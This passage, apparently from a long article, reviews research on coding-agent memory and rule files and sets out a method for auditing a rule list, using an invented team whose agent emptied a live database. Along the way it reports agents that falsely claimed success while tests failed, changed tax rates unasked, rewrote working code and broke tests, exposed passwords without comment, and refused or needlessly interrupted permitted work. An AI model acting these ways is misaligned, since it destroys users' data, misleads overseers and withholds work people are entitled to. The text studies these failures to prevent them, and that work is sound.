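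Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to memories that show an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Annotators examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted that explanation. In the household setting, however, the annotators attributed 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model, to memories that had merely helped the agent format its answer correctly. Before they had those memories, these agents had been harmless only because they couldn't carry out the instruction.

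The researchers also let GPT-4o build memories from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks. Memories of refusing the harmful ones largely prevented the rise in harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. These refusal memories are the closest thing in the experiments to cautionary failure notes, although they record correct refusals rather than failures.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the risk grows as memories accumulate. In the researchers' test on old emails from the energy company Enron, violations piled up for agents with and without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Watching an agent over time therefore can't isolate the effect of memory. Instead, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and tested each copy with the same 40 requests.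 For every answer, they also generated one without memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

Such violations include an assistant repeating information from one person's file to someone else. In simulated medical and university offices, the violation rate generally rose with the amount stored, reaching 30% to 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old material. It stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that kept only recent items. Shuffling the order of past events changed the size of the effect for some systems but didn't remove the trend, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than its order.

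The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run, so these percentages don't show how common the problem is. A random set of harmless requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The method also counts cases where memory made a safe answer unsafe but not the reverse, so it can't measure the net effect. But in a separate comparison on ordinary sequences of requests, agents with memory committed more violations overall.

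A second experiment is closer to the situation of a coding agent with a long memory file. An agent had saved a routine, such as running a health check, that would expose passwords if followed carelessly. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other development work. More notes led to more exposed passwords in all seven combinations of model and software, including those with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No agent pointed out the problem. Dilution could explain the increase, but so could the content of the added notes, which made working with settings and credentials seem normal.

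Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that examines the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in the two simulated offices, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. If the monitor withheld the memories after every warning, the agent would often lose information it could have used safely.

### Why the results differ

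In these studies, ordinary memories and failure notes had different contents and purposes, so harm from the memories should not be counted as harm from the notes.

| Study | What the notes recorded | Who judged the events | Was safety the aim? | Did the tests resemble the recorded events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Harmful actions | The agent, using rules written by people | Yes | Yes, they were the same tasks |
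| Kim and colleagues | Wrong decisions to allow or refuse | Simulated users who knew the right answer | Yes | Yes, new cases from the same test sets |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unsafe or failed tasks | The benchmark's grader | Yes, along with task success | Closely for attacks, less so for other risks |
| Shao and colleagues | Programming strategies, and actions with ratings | The agent, or invented users | No | No |
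| Zhao and colleagues | Routines and lessons, mostly from harmless tasks | Usually the agent | No | No |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Office records, emails and saved routines | Nobody | No | Partly, as similar office work |

The first three systems had advantages that most rule files lack. Somebody reliable identified each mistake, or at least told the system what a mistake looked like, and most of the tests involved the same kinds of danger. The learned notes brought no measurable improvement in the tasks without an attack, where the dangers were more varied. The other three studies, like the scope experiments in *The Memory Trap*, tested memories in situations they were never meant for. Because these differences occur together, the studies can't show which matters most. No experiment has compared safety notes from failures with memories of successes on the same agent and tests.

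The distinction between dangerous memories of success and protective memories of failure is also unclear. ReasoningBank, which produced the memories in the length-controlled experiment, stores lessons from both failed and successful attempts, and nobody has measured the effects of the two kinds on safety separately. One memory from the household tasks contains the advice to focus on the main goal and avoid distractions, which is reasonable after an unfinished task but could also discourage an agent from stopping to question a dangerous instruction.

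The kind of failure a note records may therefore matter more than whether it records a failure at all. "Never run `reset-db`" records a harmful action and makes the agent more cautious. "If old data makes a test fail, clear the database and carry on" might be written after an agent wasted an afternoon on a failing test. It is also a failure note, but it gives the agent a new reason to delete data.

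## How to audit a rule list

Auditing a rule file means deciding whether to keep, narrow, merge, move, replace or delete each rule. Nobody has compared a complete audit with leaving the file alone. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, mostly in 2026, and the other steps are recommendations.

| Step | What to do | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Record each rule's source incident, rationale, scope, owner and review date | Recommendation, though recorded rationales kept lists short in experiments |
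| 2. Search | Look for duplicates, stale references and conflicts | Tested, but the tools miss many problems |
| 3. Replay | Rerun the incident and close variants with and without the rule | Tested on a handful of incidents |
| 4. Check ordinary work | Run everyday tasks with and without the rule | Tested, usually on too few tasks to judge a single rule |
| 5. Decide | Keep, narrow, merge, move to on-demand, replace with enforcement, or delete | Some of the options tested separately |
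| 6. Recheck | Repeat the replays after a change of model | Recommendation, based on one small study |

The worked example is a file of eight rules from the team whose agent emptied the live database. The file, its incidents and all its test results are invented.

### Listing the rules

| Rule as written | Incident and rationale | Scope | Owner and review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never run `reset-db`. | The script emptied live tables because the development settings pointed to them | Any command that empties tables on live data | Database lead, March 2027 |
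| 2. Always start from a clean test database. | Leftover rows made a test fail for an afternoon | Disposable test databases | Testing lead, June 2027 |
| 3. Run `make check` before calling a task finished. | The agent reported success while tests were failing | All code changes | Testing lead, June 2027 |
| 4. ALWAYS verify with `make check` before you finish. | The same failure a month later | All code changes | Testing lead, June 2027 |
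| 5. Store customer numbers as integers. | Numbers saved as text broke a report | None now, because new numbers contain letters | Nobody |
| 6. Ask before changing any file in `billing/`. | The agent changed a tax rate without being asked | Tax rates and prices | Billing lead, March 2027 |
| 7. Sort imports alphabetically. | Unknown | All Python files | Nobody |
| 8. In data exports, put the customer number first, then the date, then the amount. | A customer's system rejected a file with reordered columns | Export code | Data lead, June 2027 |

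Most of this information won't be in the rule file. The repository's history shows when somebody added each line and what else they changed at the time, and colleagues may remember the rest. If nobody can find the incident, the auditor should note that in the entry, as in rule 7, because not knowing the reason for a rule isn't evidence that it's useless. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also recommends recording which model version made the mistake and when to test the rule again.

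### Finding duplicates, stale references and conflicts

The simplest tool looks for names that have vanished from the code. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, extracted the names of functions, files and other code elements from rule files. They flagged a name if it appeared in the code when the file was new but no longer does. They flagged at least one name in 23.0% of 356 repositories. One of them inspected 50 flags and judged 32 outdated, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The search needs only standard tools and can run automatically with every change to the code, but it misses references added in later edits. It also wouldn't catch rule 5, because the outdated part is a convention, not a name.

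A language model can compare the text with the project more broadly. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had models audit a snapshot of a personal repository with 47 known stale statements. A single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them, and three runs together found 30. All nine runs, on three models, missed the same 12. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct, so the main danger is trusting a report that finds nothing wrong. These results may overstate how much models catch, since an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47.

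Agents can also report outdated rules while they work. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose rule files contradicted the existing code, for example by asking for a different way of printing messages. The files contained no statement that the rules took precedence, but the agents followed them in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs, and Codex in 2 of 80. Codex also rewrote working code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

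Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal rule file that told agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply. With this sentence, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and both agents reported conflicts in every run. As a permanent rule, it could override a new instruction meant to change old code, though the experiment didn't test this. For an audit, a team could add the sentence to a copy of the project, run some ordinary tasks and collect the reports.

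The best accuracy figures for finding conflicts come from police rule books. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that compares sections of one American department's policies. Given two sections, it recognised 88.5% of the conflicts and 84.2% of the duplicates. When it had to find the sections within two whole documents, it caught only 61.5% of the conflicts and 56.1% of the duplicates. The test included only 26 conflicts, and models assigned most of the labels, with people checking the disputed ones.

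Searching for similar wording did even worse on conflicts, because contradictory rules may have few words in common. For example, one police rule forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty, and another requires uniform on extra paid jobs. A rule file is usually short enough for a model to check every pair instead of searching for similar wording. Eight rules make only 28 pairs. Many conflicts may not even need a model. Mason judged that a program comparing scope and wording could catch 20 of the 21 problems labelled in Claude Code's prompt. A person still has to read the results, partly because the police system raises many false alarms by design.

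An auditor who compares the rules in the invented file pair by pair will find that rules 3 and 4 are duplicates and that rules 1 and 2 conflict. Comparing the file with the code shows that rule 5 is out of date.

### Replaying the incident

To replay an incident, the developer restores the project to its state just before the failure and gives the agent the original task, running it several times with the rule and several times without it while keeping everything else the same. For `reset-db`, the settings must point to a disposable copy that looks to the agent like the live database.

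Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures in this way, three times with the fix and three times without. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and only one of those four failures recurred without its fix. In that case, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix, and an automatic check prevented this in both runs that reached it.

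This evidence doesn't justify deleting the fixes for the other three failures. In one replay, about punctuation in letters, a written ban was in place in both conditions. In another, the agent never attempted the destructive command, so the replay couldn't show whether the program that blocks it was still necessary. The sessions also read the current date from the computer, which made old deadlines look imminent, and in seven runs the agent declined the task because of them. It helps to first replay the incident with the model that originally failed. If that model doesn't fail again, the reconstruction may have left out whatever triggered the failure.

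The developer should check what the agent did as well as how the task ended. In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents against 551 rules, each written as a starting situation, an event and the required behaviour. They found violations of 89 rules with one model and 121 with another. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final state of the data showed nothing wrong. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) also warns that a test of the final result can miss a dropped intermediate step.

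In the same format, a test for rule 1 might be: given that the settings point to the live copy, when the user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the agent checks the connection and doesn't empty any tables. The test needs more than one phrasing of the request. When Quan and colleagues removed their simulated users' varied conversation strategies, they found violations of only 6 rules with the first model instead of 89.

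Testing the rule in slightly different situations shows whether it has the right scope. The hypothetical team runs three situations 20 times each without rule 1, with rule 1, and with a new version that tells the agent to check the connection and never to empty a live database.

| Situation | What the team counts | Without rule 1 | With rule 1 | With the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings point to the live copy | Agent empties it | 6 | 0 | 0 |
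| The same, but the script is now called `fresh-db` | Agent empties it | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Disposable database that needs a reset | Agent resets it | 20 | 3 | 19 |

Replaying only the original incident would have made rule 1 look perfect, because its failures appear only in the variants.

A different kind of replay can test enforcement. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record the responses an agent receives from its model and tools. A later test can replay the model's recorded request, such as one to delete a production file, and run only the new safety check live. On six recorded incidents with simulated models, these tests failed without the check and passed with it. This method can't test whether a note changes the model's behavior, because the recorded request stays the same whatever the rule file contains.

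Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the checks' code, and the tests caught 51. No test built from the same recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because those changes didn't affect how the checks handled the recorded input. None of the missed changes let the recorded action through, but some might let a slightly different action through. Testing enforcement therefore also requires replaying close variants of the recorded action.

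### Checking ordinary work

To find out whether a rule hinders other work, the developer runs everyday tasks with and without it and counts needless questions, refusals and extra steps. In the invented example, the team finds that rule 6 makes the agent stop and ask in nine of ten billing tasks that involve only comments or layout.

Task completion rates can miss such problems. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took one outdated line from each of three real projects and compared leaving, correcting and deleting it over 732 runs. One line was a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its work ran no tests, and the way the agent shortened the output could make the empty test look like a success. Agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run.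 Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the stale line than with the corrected one, an increase of a third, and no agent repaired the file.

Measuring a change in success rate also takes many tasks. Khatri estimates that about 120 are needed to show that a change in how agents receive project instructions alters the success rate by less than ten percentage points. Few teams will run that many to test one rule. They can usually get an answer much sooner by counting the behaviour the rule is meant to change, such as needless questions about billing files.

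### What removing one rule cannot show

Ablation, which means removing one rule and measuring what changes, can mislead when two rules do the same job. Suppose the agent runs `make check` in 19 of 20 sessions with both rule 3 and rule 4, in 19 with only rule 3, in 18 with only rule 4, and in 11 with neither. Each rule looks useless when the team removes it alone. If the team therefore deletes both, the agent skips the check in 9 of 20 sessions.

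Testing every subset of the rules would expose such overlaps, but even eight rules have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, which would take 5,120 runs at 20 runs each. To use fewer runs, we recommend grouping the rules that guard against the same failure, removing the whole group, and then restoring the rules one at a time. An auditor can form these groups from the inventory, which records the incident behind each rule. This method will miss overlaps that nobody suspected.

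Rare failures are harder still. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and it is good from about 30 runs upwards.

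| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three clean replays, as in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study, therefore don't rule out a failure in more than half of all runs. At the $1.15 per run that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, the 3,000 clean runs needed to bound a failure rate at one in 1,000 would cost about $3,450 for a single rule. The money would be wasted if the test environment had no connection to live data, because the accident could not happen there.

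An incident replay needs far fewer runs than ordinary testing because it creates the dangerous situation every time. Suppose the settings point to live data in one session out of 200, and an agent without the rule then empties the tables one time in five. That agent would cause about one accident per 1,000 ordinary sessions, but about four in 20 replays. If the agent with the rule gets through 60 replays without an accident, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 4.9%. Because the situation arises in only one session out of 200, that means less than one accident per 4,000 sessions. Establishing the same bound with ordinary runs would take about 12,000 of them.

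The result depends on the estimate of one in 200 and covers only situations like those in the replay. In the invented tests, the new version of rule 1 had 40 clean runs on the live copy, which is still consistent with a failure rate of about 7% whenever the settings are wrong. So auditors should never remove a safety rule just because ordinary tasks went equally well without it.

Deleting any safety rule should require a person's approval, as Chakrabarti also recommends. A test can put an upper limit on the remaining risk, but a person has to judge whether that risk is acceptable given the possible harm and whether another safeguard covers it. For example, the database lead might agree to drop the warning after revoking the agent's credentials, trying the command from the agent's account, and seeing it fail.

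### Deciding what to do with each rule

Rules 1 and 2 can become one rule that covers both kinds of database. The replays leave some risk, so the team also adds a check that blocks any command that would empty live tables. Hospitals would rank that check above the note for the same reason.

Tools can write such checks from the rules themselves. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned the rule files of 12 projects into 788 checks. People reviewed 384 of the violations the checks flagged and found 82.8% genuine. With the checks, 88.3% of an agent's finished changes had no violations, compared with 67.0% when it had only the written rules. The same checks measured compliance, so their errors may have inflated the improvement. The tool also turns vague rules into strict checks. "Use pnpm", for instance, becomes a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author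 meant only one folder.

Rule 5 can be deleted, because agents will copy the current format from the code once nothing contradicts it. An outdated rule is worth correcting instead if the agent still needs the information and can't easily find it in the code. When Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted the stale test command, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as it had with the wrong one, since it had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the command removed the extra work.

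A formatting program can take over rule 7. Dos Santos and colleagues found rules like this, which automatic tools normally check, in 62 of the 100 files they examined. Rule 8 matters only for exports, so it can move to a document that the agent opens when needed. The benefit of such moves is probably modest. In *TellOnce* (2026), giving agents only the relevant rules instead of all of them reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points and hardly changed task scores.

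| Invented file after the audit | Replaces | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before emptying any table, look up which database is connected. Never empty a live one, whatever the command is called. Start tests from a clean disposable database, where `reset-db` is fine. | Rules 1 and 2 | Narrow, merge and add enforcement |
| Run `make check` before calling a task finished. | Rules 3 and 4 | Keep one |
| In `billing/`, ask before changing tax rates or prices. | Rule 6 | Narrow |
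| For data exports, read `docs/export.md`. | Rule 8 | Move the details to on-demand |

The team should then test the new file as a whole, because changes that work separately can interfere with each other. *SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps, rewrites, drops or adds rules. Each edit must first pass a comparison on the tasks it affects. The complete revised set must then pass a comparison with the old set, or the system restores the old one. Agents trained with repeatedly revised rules outperformed agents trained with a fixed set by a relative 10% and 18% on two benchmarks. However, the system trains the model to work without the rules, so these gains don't show how much an audit would improve an ordinary rule file.

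### A written policy in use

Few projects have rules for maintaining their agent instructions, but the open-source project verl-omni does. Its *Editing Agent Instructions*, last updated in April 2026, limits AGENTS.md to 200 lines and each area-specific guide to 300. Contributors must split or prune a file that exceeds its limit rather than compress the wording.

Most of the policy is about keeping rules out. Contributors shouldn't add a rule if agents already behave correctly without it, if it contradicts or repeats another, or if it responds to a one-off incident that a code change could prevent. The checklist includes removing or combining existing rules to make room for each addition, and testing that an agent follows the new one. According to the policy, one cause of bloat is adding a rule after each incident without removing old ones.

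verl-omni's policy of asking for evidence before a rule is added is a sensible way to slow a file's growth, but parts of it could work against safety rules. An agent will nearly always pass a quick test for a one-in-1,000 failure, so a contributor might conclude that the agent needs no warning. Requiring a removal for each addition could also lead contributors to delete an old warning because nobody remembers its purpose. The policy doesn't require an owner, a review date or a new test when the model changes. verl-omni has published no figures on whether the policy works.

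### Rechecking and what to track

A new model may no longer make an old mistake, or it may apply an old rule more broadly than its predecessor did. The team should therefore repeat the replays, including variants in which the forbidden action is correct, with each new model. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's results, two older Claude models used a forbidden punctuation mark in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together used it in none of 12. This hints at such a change, but the numbers are too small to show that the mistake has disappeared.

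Between audits, five measures help to show whether the list is working. They are recommendations, and no study has tested them as a set.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Repeats of a recorded failure per 1,000 sessions | A rare failure can stay at zero by luck |
| New failures | Failures that match no recorded incident | The count rises when people look harder |
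| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate tasks that the agent refuses, abandons or needlessly interrupts | Users may stop asking for such tasks |
| Rule count | Always-loaded and on-demand rules, counted separately | Moving rules elsewhere makes the main file look shorter |
| Share of rules with a rationale | Rules whose recorded reason a later maintainer could check | A vague remark can pass for a reason |

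It takes time to see whether a failure will recur. Of the 118 failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, 39 recurred, 8 did not, and 71 had an unknown outcome, mostly because less than a week had passed since the fix.

The same repository shows why on-demand rules belong in the count. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi limited the size of the main rule file, it shrank from 3,543 words to 1,435 within four weeks. But rules moved into other files, and the total reached 17,366 words four days after the limit took effect. Pruning by hand cut the total to 11,877 words, but three weeks later it had grown to 15,122.
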